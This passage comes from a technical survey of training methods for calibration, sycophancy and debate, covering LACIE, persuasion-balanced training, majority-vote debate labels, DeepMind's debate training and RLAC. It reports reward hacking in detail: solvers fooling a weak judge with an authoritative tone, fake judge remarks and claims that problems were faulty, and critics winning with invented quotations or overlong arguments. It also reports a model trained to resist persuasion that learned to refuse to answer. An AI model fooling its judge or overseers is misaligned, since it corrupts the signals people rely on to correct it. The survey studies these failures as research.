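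Developers also don't know how much motivated reasoning to expect in practice. Howe and Carroll doubt that a leading company would train on data that conflicted entirely with its own rules, and ask what would happen if 5% of the examples did. The model might show the bad behaviour about 5% of the time, ignore the bad examples, or learn which users reward the behaviour and rationalise only for them. Howe and Carroll believe their tasks did not require step-by-step reasoning, and leave open whether motivated reasoning would be weaker on problems that do.

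One experiment could combine the two lines of work. A researcher could repeat the Risky and Safe training with and without a separately rewarded confession, then give each model opposing constitutions. The confessions would show whether the model can report the influence of its earlier rewards, and the answers would show whether that influence had weakened.

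## Training with other agents as listeners and persuaders

A confession is a model's report on its own answer, but developers can also train a model on how other models respond to what it writes. Training with a simulated listener has improved calibration and increased abstention. Training on persuasive dialogues has made models harder to talk out of correct answers while leaving them about as willing to accept corrections. Training a model on the majority answer from a debate among several copies of itself has raised accuracy, but hardly any studies have measured its effect on calibration or sycophancy.

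### A listener who cannot check the answer

People judge an unfamiliar answer partly by how sure it sounds. A model can sound sure without stating a numerical confidence, for example by adding details, adopting an authoritative tone or inventing a memory of seeing a film it was asked about. In *LACIE*, Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024) trained models to use such signals only when the answer is right.

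The model being trained is the speaker. To produce the training data, Mistral-7B wrote ten responses to each of 10,000 TriviaQA questions. The same model, acting as the listener, gave a probability of accepting each response. The researchers told the listener to ignore its own knowledge, but it did not do this reliably, so they also deleted the answer from each response, leaving only the wording around it. A response counted as accepted if the listener's probability was above the median, 0.66. The researchers also checked each answer against the known one, and ranked the four combinations of correct or incorrect and accepted or rejected.

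| | Listener accepts | Listener rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer | Best (tied) | Second |
| Wrong answer | Worst | Best (tied) |

Two responses to the same question form a preference pair if their ranks differ. The researchers trained the speaker with DPO on the roughly 14,000 pairs this produced.

The ranking makes the speaker cautious. Suppose the two best outcomes are worth 1, a rejected right answer is worth u and an accepted wrong answer is worth v, with v below u. If the listener accepts whatever sounds sure, an answer with probability p of being right earns p + (1−p)v when it sounds sure and (1−p) + pu when it sounds doubtful. Sounding sure is better when

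$$\frac{p}{1-p} > \frac{1-v}{1-u}$$

The right-hand side is always above 1, so the speaker should sound sure only when p is above 0.5. With u = 0 and v = −1, the threshold is two-thirds. But DPO uses only the order of the outcomes, so a developer cannot set an exact threshold by choosing u and v.

The ranking also has a loophole, because a wrong answer that sounds doubtful ranks as high as a right answer that sounds convincing, and higher than a right answer that sounds doubtful. Models that Damani and colleagues trained on the Brier score alone exploited a similar loophole by giving worthless answers with zero confidence. LACIE's speakers did not do this, perhaps because training lasted at most 250 steps and DPO penalises moving far from the starting model. Their accuracy on the questions they still answered stayed roughly the same.

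### Results with simulated and human listeners

The table shows results on 1,000 new TriviaQA questions. "Correctness only" means DPO on preference pairs that rank right answers above wrong ones, without regard to the listener. AUROC and ECE are calculated from the listener's probability of accepting an answer, not from the speaker's stated confidence.

| Speaker | Training | AUROC | ECE | Right among accepted | Abstained |
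|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | None | 0.54 | 0.15 | 56% | 1% |
| Mistral-7B | Correctness only | 0.58 | 0.16 | 63% | 9% |
| Mistral-7B | LACIE | 0.74 | 0.12 | 69% | 25% |
| Llama3-8B | None | 0.57 | 0.19 | 55% | 13% |
| Llama3-8B | Correctness only | 0.63 | 0.24 | 63% | 10% |
| Llama3-8B | LACIE | 0.72 | 0.12 | 70% | 35% |
| Llama3-70B | None | 0.53 | 0.27 | 58% | 13% |
| Llama3-70B | Correctness only | 0.65 | 0.21 | 78% | 12% |
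| Llama3-70B | LACIE | 0.80 | 0.14 | 84% | 33% |

LACIE had the best AUROC and ECE on all three models. The ECE comparison somewhat favors LACIE, because the calculation excludes abstentions and LACIE's speakers abstained most.

The rise in abstention is surprising, since none of the training responses was an abstention. The untrained Mistral-7B was much less accurate on the questions that the trained version declined, so the trained version mostly abstained when it should have. The effect was smaller in Llama models that their developer had already fine-tuned for chat. The 70-billion-parameter chat model's abstention rate rose from about 2% to about 5%.

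Stengel-Eskin and colleagues also tested LACIE on people. Five annotators played a trivia game in which they accepted or rejected a teammate's answers. The answers came from Mistral-7B before and after training. The researchers discarded questions whose answers the annotators knew.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 31 of 37 | 30 of 37 |
| Wrong answers accepted | 32 of 42 | 17 of 41 |

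The annotators accepted about half as many wrong answers and almost as many right ones. A speaker trained against a fixed listener could have learned wording that affects only that listener, and this result is evidence that it did not. The test was small, though, with five people and fewer than 80 questions for each version.

Wen and colleagues found that training for approval made wrong answers more convincing. LACIE avoids rewarding convincing wrong answers by checking each answer against a known correct answer, but it still rewards right answers for sounding convincing. When asked which month Pearl Harbor was attacked, the trained model answered correctly, claimed 100% confidence and gave as its reason "Pearl Harbor. Duh." The researchers warn that users may find this tone off-putting.

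Most confidence rewards from 2025 and 2026 use no listener and instead score the model's stated confidence against the known answer. This is simpler, but it does not train tone or detail. Other work keeps the listener and trains it too. *Direct Preference Optimization for Adaptive Concept-based Explanations* (2025) trains a speaker to explain an image classifier's decisions, then trains the listener on the new explanations, and repeats. The two can adapt to each other, but a changing listener is a less stable stand-in for a human reader.

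LACIE's speaker also gives only one answer, so the experiment did not measure sycophancy. If a user replies "Are you certain about that?", a well-calibrated model should lower its confidence only if it has a reason to. *Confidence Should Be Calibrated More Than One Turn Deep* (2026) extends calibration to conversations of up to five turns that include such expressions of doubt.

### Dialogues with good and bad persuasion

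Models that learn to resist pressure may also reject valid corrections. Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal, who also developed LACIE, addressed this with persuasion-balanced training (PBT) in *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion* (2024). They had two fixed models, Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, discuss TriviaQA questions. Both models first answered independently, because otherwise the second tended to copy the first. The models then took turns as persuader and listener. The researchers prompted the persuader to use logic, emotional appeals or claims of credibility, and the listener to accept or resist persuasion.

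Each prompt produced a different reply, so every discussion branched into a tree. A branch ended when the models agreed or after four turns. Each reply y received the score

$$s(y) = \text{correct}(y) + \sum_{y'} s(y')$$

where correct(y) is 1 if the reply gives the right answer and 0 otherwise, and the sum covers the replies that directly follow it. Suppose a model says that Canberra is the capital of Australia, and its partner argues for Sydney. If the model insists on Canberra and both of its partner's possible next replies concede, its reply scores 3. If it gives in to Sydney, the branch ends and the reply scores 0. The higher-scoring reply becomes the preferred one in a DPO pair.

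Most pairs in the resulting data favoured resistance, so the researchers removed some of them until resisting and accepting were equally common. For comparison, they also trained models on only one kind of pair. They then tested each model on new dialogues in which it had to keep a right answer or give up a wrong one. In each cell of the table, the first figure is the percentage of right answers the model kept, and the second is the percentage of wrong answers it corrected.

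| Training | Mistral-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.1-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.3 / 65.6 | 27.1 / 59.2 | 54.5 / 61.5 |
| Accepting only | 20.9 / 62.6 | 27.6 / 57.4 | 41.7 / 66.2 |
| Resisting only | 64.7 / 22.4 | 54.7 / 19.4 | 50.7 / 13.7 |
| Both | 53.0 / 59.2 | 61.7 / 60.2 | 80.4 / 68.7 |

A model that never changed its answer would score 100 for keeping right answers and 0 for correcting wrong ones, an average of 50. Both untrained small models average less than that, as does every model trained only to resist. Training on both kinds of pair raised the averages to 56, 61 and 75. The only score that fell was Mistral-7B's rate of correcting its wrong answers, which dropped by 6 points.

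Training only to accept had little effect on acceptance, perhaps because the models already gave in often. In some runs, the 70-billion-parameter model trained only to resist learned to refuse to answer at all.

That failure shows why a test needs to report accuracy as well as resistance to challenges. When the researchers answered the 70-billion-parameter model with "I don't think so. Are you sure?", the untrained version's accuracy fell from 73.1% to 40.1%. The version trained only to resist hardly changed, from 43.9% to 43.5%, but it was much less accurate to begin with. With both kinds of training, accuracy was 73.2% before the challenge and 73.4% after it. Training only to resist still had an advantage when every challenge was misleading. In a test where an adversary argued for false claims over several rounds, the untrained model adopted 60.8% of them, the version trained only to resist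 15.1%, and the version trained on both 22.7%.

Stengel-Eskin and colleagues found that the probabilities the trained 8-billion-parameter model gave to its current answer and to the proposed one predicted whether it would switch in 96% of cases. How confident each side sounded made no significant difference. This is a good defence against confident but wrong claims, but it only works on questions where the model already gives the correct answer a higher probability than the wrong one. If the model gives a popular misconception the higher probability, a user who is right may have trouble correcting it.

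The training also made the model a more reliable partner. When an untrained 70-billion-parameter model discussed trivia with an untrained 8-billion-parameter one, their accuracy depended heavily on which model answered first, because that model was the first to face a counterargument. If the stronger model went first, the weaker one often made its answers worse. PBT on the stronger model removed most of this effect and raised the pair's average accuracy from 71.7% to about 74%. On StrategyQA, a set of common-sense questions, PBT again made the order matter much less, but the pair with the trained model did no better than the untrained pair did when its models answered in the better order.

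These tests measure sycophancy towards another speaker and willingness to accept corrections. They do not measure calibration, and the training did not reward abstention. The two models that wrote the dialogues were not updated during training, so the trained model learned to handle their arguments rather than those of an opponent that was also learning.

### The majority answer as a label

LACIE and PBT both need questions with known answers. *Self-Improvement of Language Models by Post-Training on Multi-Agent Debate* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026) replaces the known answer with a vote among copies of the model. In its method, MACA, three copies each solve a problem, read one another's solutions and answer again. The most common final answer becomes the label, and the model trains on the responses, with those that reached this answer marked as good and the others as bad. Copies of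 the updated model can then debate to produce new labels.

The other agents stay fixed while the policy trains on one batch of debates, then change with it, but they are not trained as opponents. Almost all of the improvement came in the first round of this loop, and later rounds typically added 1 to 3 points.

The researchers also trained on the true answers to find out how much the missing labels matter. The table shows the accuracy of models answering alone, without debate, averaged over the four models tested, which had 2 to 8 billion parameters. KTO is a method related to DPO that trains on individual good and bad responses instead of pairs.

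| Training | MATH, true labels | MATH, majority | GSM8K, true labels | GSM8K, majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 23.9% | 24.0% | 47.6% | 48.4% |
| KTO | 25.0% | 32.8% | 55.4% | 65.0% |
| DPO | 34.4% | 36.6% | 63.9% | 66.3% |
| GRPO | 31.3% | 30.2% | 57.7% | 55.4% |

Before training, average accuracy was 23.3% on MATH and 51.4% on GSM8K. Majority answers worked about as well as true answers as training labels. With KTO, majority labels led to a much higher average, nearly all of it because Llama-3B's accuracy collapsed when trained on true labels. The two kinds of label were about equal on the other three models.

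The labels work well despite their errors because responses in the majority are better on average than those in the minority. In a sample of 742 problems, 68.0% of the majority responses were right, compared with 28.1% of the minority responses, so about a third of the "good" responses were wrong.

Part of the improvement also had little to do with truth. The researchers limited responses to 256 tokens, and the untrained models often reached the limit before giving an answer. Either kind of label could teach a model to finish in time. Without the limit, and at full numerical precision, the smallest model's improvement on MATH shrank from 15 percentage points to 6. Its improvement on GSM8K stayed at about 25 points, so brevity explains only some of the gains.

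Samanta and colleagues measured accuracy and self-consistency, the share of a model's sampled answers that agree with its most common one. A model can be consistent without being calibrated, since it can give the same wrong answer every time. In three tests without the token limit, training raised consistency by 0.3 to 3.2 points more than it raised accuracy. If users treat consistency as a measure of confidence, as in the semantic entropy filter, this would be a small step towards overconfidence. A proper test would check whether disagreement among the model's sampled answers still predicts its mistakes after training.

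*Debate, Train, Evolve* (Srivastava, Bi and colleagues, 2025) used a similar loop. It trained a student with GRPO, rewarding it mainly for matching the group's answer, and then returned the student to the debates. One round raised accuracy on a hard set of school mathematics problems by an average of 8.92 points across six models. A second round added little and often lowered accuracy.

### Why agreeing copies can be wrong

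If three copies are each right with probability p, their errors are independent and all wrong copies give the same answer, the majority is right with probability

$$3p^2 - 2p^3$$

If three copies of a model answer independently and each is correct with probability p, their majority answer is correct with probability 3p² − 2p³. Voting therefore helps at p = 0.7, where this is 0.78, but at p = 0.4 it is 0.35, so the majority label is worse than a single answer. Real copies share their training and therefore many of their errors, which makes their agreement weaker evidence than the formula implies.

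In one of MACA's debates, three copies of a model were asked how far a car can go on a 12-gallon tank if it used 4 gallons to travel 100 miles. One copy correctly answered 300 miles. The other two answered 48, one of them after a garbled calculation, so 48 became the majority answer. Training on this debate would teach the model to prefer the wrong answer.

Sycophancy could make matters worse. If the third copy had given in, the vote would have been unanimous, and the label would have looked more certain while being just as wrong. A unanimous debate provides no training signal for DPO, which needs a good and a bad response to the same problem. But GRPO would reinforce the shared mistake, because it rewards new responses for matching the recorded answer.

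Srivastava and colleagues ran debates among three copies of a 1.5-billion-parameter model and found that in 28% of them, an agent copied another's wrong answer without adding any new reasoning. Telling agents to criticise specific steps and to change their answers only with a new argument cut the average rate to 13%. This reduction came from the prompt, and the researchers did not test whether the trained student model was less sycophantic towards users.

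*Peacemaker or Troublemaker* (2025) formally defined sycophancy between agents and used prompts to vary it, from agents that readily disagree to agents that put harmony first. According to *The Cost of Consensus* (2026), that work showed sycophancy makes groups settle too early and leaves them less accurate than a single agent. *The Cost of Consensus* also found that identical models did better when each corrected its own work in isolation than when they debated without guidance. It cites Wynn and colleagues, who found that agents switched from right to wrong answers under peer pressure even when stronger models outnumbered weaker ones.

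### Agreement without a change of mind

Agents' statements of agreement are a poor guide to whether they have changed position. Qian (2026), in *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?*, had groups of two or three recent models discuss 50 political and social questions. Models reported strong agreement with the previous speaker in 71–96% of replies when the prompt asked for a friendly tone, but in only 10–19% when it asked for a hostile one. Yet in every type of group, the models ended with the option they had first chosen in at least 92% of comparisons.

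Qian used opinion questions, which have no correct answers, so this result does not necessarily conflict with the reports of agents abandoning right answers. It also provides little evidence about how often a mathematical debate ends in error. It does suggest that developers should compare agents' answers before and after a discussion instead of counting expressions of agreement.

An agent may also change its answer without changing what it internally represents. *Silent Dissent* (2026) reports that agents that yield to a majority still represent their original premise. If so, a label chosen by majority vote can discard information that the outvoted agent still has.

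Reducing sycophancy may not be enough to stop agents from converging on the same views. *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse* (2026) studied groups of agents whose outputs grow more alike as they interact. The researchers weakened a direction in the agents' activations associated with sycophancy. This greatly reduced sycophancy on a separate test, but the groups still converged. They conclude that sycophancy is neither the only cause nor the main one. It may still contribute, since they did not remove the direction completely.

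A developer who has true labels can instead reward agents for correcting the group. In Pulici, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *MADA-RL*, three generators answer a mathematics problem and three critics then write their own answers after reading the generators'. Leaving aside a small bonus for brevity, a critic's advantage is

$$A = 2\,(c - g)$$

where c is 1 if the critic is right and 0 if it is wrong, and g is the share of generators that were right. If one generator in three was right, a right critic gets +1.33 and a wrong one −0.67. If all three were right, a right critic gets 0 and a wrong one −2. Copying a wrong majority therefore lowers the critic's score if one generator was right, but a critic that repeats a mistake all three generators made gets 0.

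The method raised a 1.5-billion-parameter model's average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks from 39.9% to 41.9%, and its critics improved on the generators' answers more often than those of any other model tested. Subtracting g may have contributed less to these results than Pulici and colleagues say. Because g is the same for every answer to a given problem, subtracting it in theory makes learning less noisy without changing what the critic learns on average. The generators also stay fixed while the critics train, so neither side has to adapt to an improving opponent. The study measured accuracy but not calibration, abstention or sycophancy.

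## Debate training compared with a fixed judge

In MADA-RL, critics learned to correct generators that stayed the same. In debate training, both sides learn, and whatever reward one side gains, the other loses. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate training in 2018, hoping that a judge who could not find an error alone would recognise it once an opponent pointed it out. Google DeepMind tested the idea in August 2026 on mathematics problems. When a model was trained against a weaker judge, its accuracy rose at first, then fell as it learned to fool the judge. When a critic trained alongside the model, accuracy rose slightly higher and stayed there. The experiment did not measure calibration, abstention or sycophancy, and no published study seems to have compared trained critics with fixed judges or reward models on these traits.

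### The turns and the rewards

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a single policy as both solver and critic. (RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which a language model's verdicts serve as the reward.) The policy was a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model, and the judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which the researchers never updated. On its own, the judge solved 66.7% of the validation problems. The policy started slightly below that and soon overtook it, much as a new model would if a developer used the previous generation to judge it.

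The solver reads a problem, reasons in private and writes a solution that ends in a final answer. The critic reads the problem and the solution, also reasons in private, and writes a short criticism. The judge reads everything except the private reasoning and decides whether the final answer is right. In a longer version, the solver replies to the criticism before the judge decides. The baseline has no critic, so the judge reads only the problem and the solution.

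The judge votes eight times on each exchange. The solver's reward r is the share of votes in its favour, and the critic's reward is 1 − r. If six of the eight votes go to the solver, it gets 0.75 and the critic gets 0.25. Averaging the votes makes the reward less noisy. If the judge accepts a solution 75% of the time, a single vote has a standard deviation of 0.43, but the average of eight independent votes has a standard deviation of 0.15.

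The same network learns to be both solver and critic. For each problem, the training program picks one turn at random and has the network write several versions of that turn. Each version leads to its own verdict, and the network learns only from the turn that varied. In a two-turn debate, about half of each batch therefore trains solving and half trains criticism. Brown-Cohen and Kenton, in a post with the same title as the paper, explain that a developer would deploy only the solver's first answer. The critic is there to make the training reward more accurate.

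The researchers knew the right answers but used them only to measure progress, except in a third set-up, where they trained the solver on verifiable rewards to find an approximate ceiling on its performance.

### Measuring the judge

A judge can look fairly accurate while losing its ability to tell right solutions from wrong ones. Kenton and colleagues therefore used the Matthews correlation coefficient:

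$$\text{MCC}=(a_{\text{right}}-a_{\text{wrong}})\sqrt{\frac{s(1-s)}{q(1-q)}}$$

Here a_right is the share of right solutions that the judge accepts, a_wrong is the share of wrong solutions it accepts, s is the share of all solutions that are right, and q is the share of all solutions that the judge accepts. A perfect judge scores 1, and a judge whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth scores 0.

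Suppose a judge assesses 100 solutions, 70 of them right, before and after a policy has learned to fool it.

| | Right, accepted | Right, rejected | Wrong, accepted | Wrong, rejected | Average reward | Judge's accuracy | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 60 | 10 | 10 | 20 | 0.70 | 80% | 0.52 |
| After | 69 | 1 | 27 | 3 | 0.96 | 72% | 0.20 |

The policy receives over a third more reward than before but solves no more problems. The judge's accuracy drops by only eight points, because most solutions are correct and a judge that accepts nearly all of them is usually right. The Matthews correlation falls by more than half. Kenton and colleagues define reward hacking as a decline in this correlation during training.

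### Peak accuracy and what followed

| Training | Runs | Peak accuracy | Lower end of 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge alone (baseline) | 3 | 72.6% | 71.7% |
| Debate | 4 | 74.7% | 73.7% |
| Verifiable rewards | 1 | 77.3% | 75.9% |

Debate training closed about 45% of the gap between the baseline and training with verifiable rewards (2.1 of 4.7 points). That percentage is uncertain because it depends on a single run with verifiable rewards. If the true score with verifiable rewards were 75.9%, debate would have closed about two-thirds of the gap.

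Kenton and colleagues estimate a 99.87% probability that debate's peak is truly higher than the baseline's. They acknowledge that this is overconfident, because it treats several attempts at the same problem as independent. They also used the same validation data to choose each run's best point and to measure it, which slightly inflates every peak. This may inflate debate's peak more than the baseline's, because debate's long plateau offers more chances of a high reading by luck than the baseline's brief peak does.

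The more important difference came after the peak, when the baseline's reward kept rising while its accuracy fell and the judge's Matthews correlation steadily declined. With debate, the correlation stayed stable for much longer and accuracy stayed near its peak. A developer training the baseline on mathematics could check the answers and stop at its best point, but on a task without known answers, the developer would see only the rising reward and could easily train past the peak.

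The solver learned more slowly under debate, which by itself could have delayed reward hacking. To keep training stable with two players, the researchers cut the learning rate to a quarter, and only half of each batch trained the solver's first answer. The paper describes no baseline run at the lower rate. But if slower learning had only delayed the same changes, the peak would have come later at the same height, and debate's peak was higher. Matches between earlier and later versions of the two players also suggest that both had stopped improving after about 40% of training, and accuracy held from then on.

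### How the solver fooled the judge

The baseline's solver learned to tailor its solutions to the judge. It adopted an authoritative tone, relied on shortcuts and sometimes declared the problem faulty. It also added remarks written as if they came from the judge or an opponent, and about 90% of its solutions contained them by the time training was 30% complete. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. With a critic present, the solver still took shortcuts and occasionally called a problem faulty, but it did not develop the other behaviours.

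Learning to fool a judge may also generalise more easily than learning to solve problems. When the researchers trained on a fifth of the data, the model trained with verifiable rewards did much better on its training problems than on new ones. The baseline's gap in reward between training and new problems widened much less. Kenton and colleagues suggest that a judge tends to make the same errors on every problem, whereas each problem requires somewhat different mathematics. If so, a few exploitable problems in a training set could teach a model to deceive the judge on all of them.

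The researchers also tried two simpler defences. In one, the judge compared two solutions and chose the better one, but the policy fooled it even faster than in the baseline. In the other, the solver had to write short numbered steps, but its accuracy peaked lower and then fell more severely.

### A critic that stopped conceding

The critic's usual instructions were to confirm a correct solution and criticise only errors that mattered. Early in training it often did so, but later it rarely conceded, because its reward depended only on the verdict. Suppose a correct solution would get seven of the judge's eight votes if the critic conceded, but six if it quibbled. The critic's reward would be 0.125 for conceding and 0.25 for quibbling. A second prompt, with instructions to make the strongest case against the solution, eventually led to the same behaviour.

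Some of the trained critic's objections were sound, such as pointing to a step the solver had skipped. Others quibbled with the problem's wording, and these sometimes won a vote or two but seldom a majority. Brown-Cohen and Kenton accept this and compare the critic to a lawyer who argues a case whatever the facts. They care only whether the solver's first answer is correct and aligned.

The deployed model, however, is the same network that played the critic. About half of its training rewarded it for arguing against solutions that were often right. The prompts may keep the two roles apart, but the researchers did not test whether the model also argues against correct solutions in its ordinary replies.

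Rewards can also override an instruction to deceive. In another experiment, the researchers told the solver to give wrong answers. Its accuracy started low, but it soon stopped following the instruction and reached a peak similar to that under an ordinary prompt, both with and without a critic. Accuracy again fell after the peak in the baseline but not in debate. Ignoring a prompt is easier than unlearning a trained habit, so the result is weak evidence about models whose misbehaviour comes from earlier rewards, like Howe and Carroll's.

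### Does the critic need to keep learning?

The improvement could come from adding a critic or from training it. Kenton and colleagues report that preliminary runs with frozen critics did no better than the baseline, and conclude that training the two players together is essential. They give no figures for these runs. The frozen critics were also outside models accessed through an API, so part of the difference could come from the choice of critic.

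Arcadia Alignment (2026), in *Debate with Self-Play Best-of-N Optimization*, reached nearly the opposite result. The group did not train any models. For each question, it had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write 50 solutions and 50 criticisms of each, and a weaker judge scored every combination. It then imitated training by selecting better-scoring responses more often. If the policy draws n solutions at random from the N available and keeps the one with the highest score, the solution ranked k from the bottom comes out with probability

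$$\left(\frac{k}{N}\right)^n-\left(\frac{k-1}{N}\right)^n$$

With 50 solutions, the best one has a 2% chance of being selected at n = 1 and an 18% chance at n = 10. The researchers used the same formula with the ranking reversed to select the criticisms that hurt the solver most. They could therefore vary the selection pressure on each player separately.

Selecting solutions by the judge's score alone lowered accuracy on programming problems, although the judge accepted more of the solutions. Adding an unselected criticism removed this effect. Selecting stronger criticisms then made no significant difference on these problems or on the study's other two tasks, visual puzzles and formal proofs. The main experiment covered only 28 questions, and the researchers say it cannot show whether optimising the critic is useful, unnecessary or harmful.

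The two studies could both be right because they apply different kinds of optimization pressure. Selection can only choose among responses the model already writes, one question at a time. Reinforcement learning can develop a trick that works on every question, as DeepMind's baseline did, and a fixed critic may be unable to counter a trick that is new to it. Arcadia Alignment makes a similar point about its method. A decisive test would train the solver twice against the same starting critic, once with the critic frozen and once with it learning, changing nothing else.

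### When the critic fools the judge

Training the critic creates a second opportunity for reward hacking. In DeepMind's preliminary runs, the critic had no length limit. Its criticisms grew much longer and it soon won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured long arguments. Brown-Cohen and Kenton report that accuracy then collapsed. The researchers then set limits of 50, 100 or 150 words, with a penalty that grew with each excess word. Training was stable at all three limits, although at 150 words the critic became more aggressive and occasionally dominated.

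One drawback of the limits is that a subtle error may take more than 150 words to explain. Kenton and colleagues believe that, with current models, the critic will fool the judge by default unless the developer restrains the players. The critic has an advantage because it sees the solution before it writes, whereas the solver has to prepare for any criticism.

In a similar experiment, which Kenton and colleagues discuss, Wells and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-30B-A3B as both solver and critic on MATH, again with a weaker judge. This time the critic did exploit the judge, learning to win with spurious criticisms. The judge's verdicts got worse, but the solver's accuracy still rose.

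These two results are compatible because the solver's training depends on differences in reward. Suppose a critic has led the judge to accept only 20% of correct solutions and 10% of wrong ones. The judge is now wrong about most correct solutions, but a correct solution still earns twice as much reward on average as a wrong one, so training still favours it. The solver's accuracy should suffer once the critic gets correct and wrong solutions rejected equally often.

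Kenton and colleagues think their result differed from that of Wells and colleagues partly because Qwen3 could already solve most of the MATH problems and the judge could already assess most solutions. They think this is also why Wells and colleagues limited the solver's reasoning to 768 tokens, which artificially weakened it. The DeepMind experiment used harder problems, more capable models and word limits, and it updated all the network's weights. The two experiments differ in too many ways to tell which difference mattered.

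### A weaker judge and a third turn

The researchers then weakened their judge by switching off its reasoning and limiting its verdicts to fewer than 50 words. Without a critic, the solver fooled this judge very quickly. Adding a critic slowed the decline in the judge's Matthews correlation, and letting the solver reply to the critic slowed it further. Accuracy was lowest without a critic, higher with one, and highest with the reply. With the reply, training under the weakened judge nearly matched the accuracy of two-turn debate under the normal judge, where the extra turn brought no gain.

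In debates before the weak judge, the critic invented quotations from the solution or claimed that the solver had misread the problem, and put its claims in bold or capitals. The solver replied in much the same style. But the judge paid more attention to mathematical details when it read both sides, perhaps because each side's exaggerations drew it to the disputed passages.

Another experiment suggests that the judge limits what even an honest critic can achieve. The researchers froze the solver and trained only the critic, using the true answers. The critic learned to classify solutions as right or wrong reasonably well when rewarded for doing so, but improved only slowly when rewarded for getting the judge to reach the right verdict. It could therefore recognise many errors that it struggled to convey to the judge, possibly because the judge's verdicts were noisy or because it seldom changed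 its verdict.

### Debate without training

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, May 2026) examines what a judge needs to benefit from a critic, without training any models. A stronger model proposed an answer to a programming or logic problem, and a weaker model judged it. In debate, a critic could agree or disagree with the answer. In the comparison condition, called consultancy, the proposer argued for its answer without opposition.

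They measured the judge by macro-F1, the average of its F1 scores for "right" and "wrong" verdicts. An F1 score combines the share of the judge's verdicts of one kind that are correct with the share of cases of that kind that it finds. The table also shows how often each model solved the problems by itself.

| Task | Proposer and critic | Judge | Proposer alone | Judge alone | Change with debate |
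|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 73.7% | 65.2% | +14.0 points |
| Programming | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 67.7% | 59.0% | +1.4 points |
| Programming | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 65.2% | 52.0% | −0.2 points |
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 62.5% | 12.5% | +14.0 points |
| Logic | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 60.5% | 28.8% | +15.7 points |

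Debate helped in three of the five pairings, and the changes in the other two were within noise. The first gain shrank to 7.3 points when the judge had a simpler prompt, because consultancy then worked better. In the three successful pairings, judges accepted wrong answers 7 to 10 percentage points less often, with little change in how often they rejected right ones. Accepting fewer wrong answers is more useful for training than rejecting fewer right ones, because accepting a wrong answer teaches the policy to repeat it.

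Pairings succeeded when the critic was better than the unaided judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. gpt-oss-20B had checked the answer for itself in 67–82% of its correct verdicts in consultancy, but in only 16–31% with a critic present. A judge that stops checking because a critic has objected is deferring to the critic, much as a sycophantic model defers to a user.

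Elasky and colleagues acknowledge that five pairings are too few to establish a rule. They also found that replies after the first criticism almost never changed the verdict, whereas a third turn helped DeepMind's weakened judge. Elasky and colleagues used untrained debaters, so a reply could still be useful once training has taught a critic to bluff.

*When does debate help a weak judge?*, a post the same researchers updated in June, adds a mathematics setting and describes the requirement as a minimum level of capability in the judge. That capability can't be the ability to solve the problems alone, since Gemini 3 Flash solved only one in eight and still gained 14 points. This is loosely consistent with DeepMind's results, in which the weakened judge benefited from a critic but still became worse at telling right from wrong over training.

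### Earlier training on assigned sides

Debate training had improved a judge's accuracy in one earlier study. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model to argue about short stories. The two debaters could read the story, and each defended one of two answers. The judge, a fine-tuned GPT-4 Turbo, saw only the passages of it that they quoted. An attempt to train debaters by Radhakrishnan in 2023 had not significantly improved a judge's accuracy.

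The researchers trained the model on its own debates with a variant of DPO that used the judge's confidence as the reward. Debate training raised the judge's accuracy by 4 percentage points. For comparison, they trained a consultant to defend an assigned answer with no opponent, and the judge became no more accurate as the consultant grew more persuasive.

The trained debater quoted almost twice as much of the story as before, while the trained consultant seemed to quote less and mostly repeated its quotations. The debater's improvement carried over better to a judge it had not trained with. The two judges' estimates of how often each version should win had a correlation of 0.98 for debaters and 0.51 for consultants. This suggests that the consultant had learned what persuaded one particular judge.

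The debaters showed little sign of winning by refuting each other. Over all stages of training, the judge was right 77% of the time with debate, 75% with two consultants who had not seen each other's arguments, and 68% with a single consultant. Most of debate's advantage over a single consultant therefore comes from the judge reading a case for each answer. In DeepMind's two-turn debate, by contrast, the critic argues against the only answer proposed and never suggests another.

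Arnesen and colleagues used GPT-4 Turbo as their judge. Before fine-tuning, it was overconfident and agreed with the consultant 72% of the time, although the consultant defended the right answer only half the time. Fine-tuning on human judgments made it more accurate and better calibrated. The researchers did not measure calibration or sycophancy in the models they trained to argue.

### A trained critic against a learned reward model

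DeepMind's baseline used a prompted judge, not a reward model fitted to human preferences. The two have similar weaknesses, but a learned reward model's scores can drift further from the truth on responses unlike those in its training data, so debate's advantage over a reward model may differ in size. *RLAC* (2025) provides a more direct comparison. Its generator writes a biography, and its critic names one fact in it that is probably false. An outside program checks that fact against Wikipedia. If the fact is false, the critic earns 1 and the generator 0; otherwise the rewards are reversed. Both models learn from the result through DPO.

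With c standing for any fact the critic might name, the ideal version of the game is

$$\max_{\text{generator}}\ \min_{\text{critic}}\ \mathbb{E}\big[\text{check}(\text{biography}, c)\big]$$

Against a perfect critic, the generator earns a reward of 1 only if every fact is correct. For a biography with 20 independent facts, each 95% likely to be right, the generator would average 0.36. Replacing one fact with another that is only 60% likely to be right would lower this to 0.23. The game therefore rewards the generator for leaving out doubtful claims, which is close to abstaining on part of an answer.

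The table shows results for eight-sentence biographies. ArmoRM is a fixed reward model, and FactTune-FS uses no critic and trains on checks of every fact. Precision is the share of facts that are correct.

| Training | Qwen3-4B, correct | False | Precision | Qwen3-8B, correct | False | Precision |
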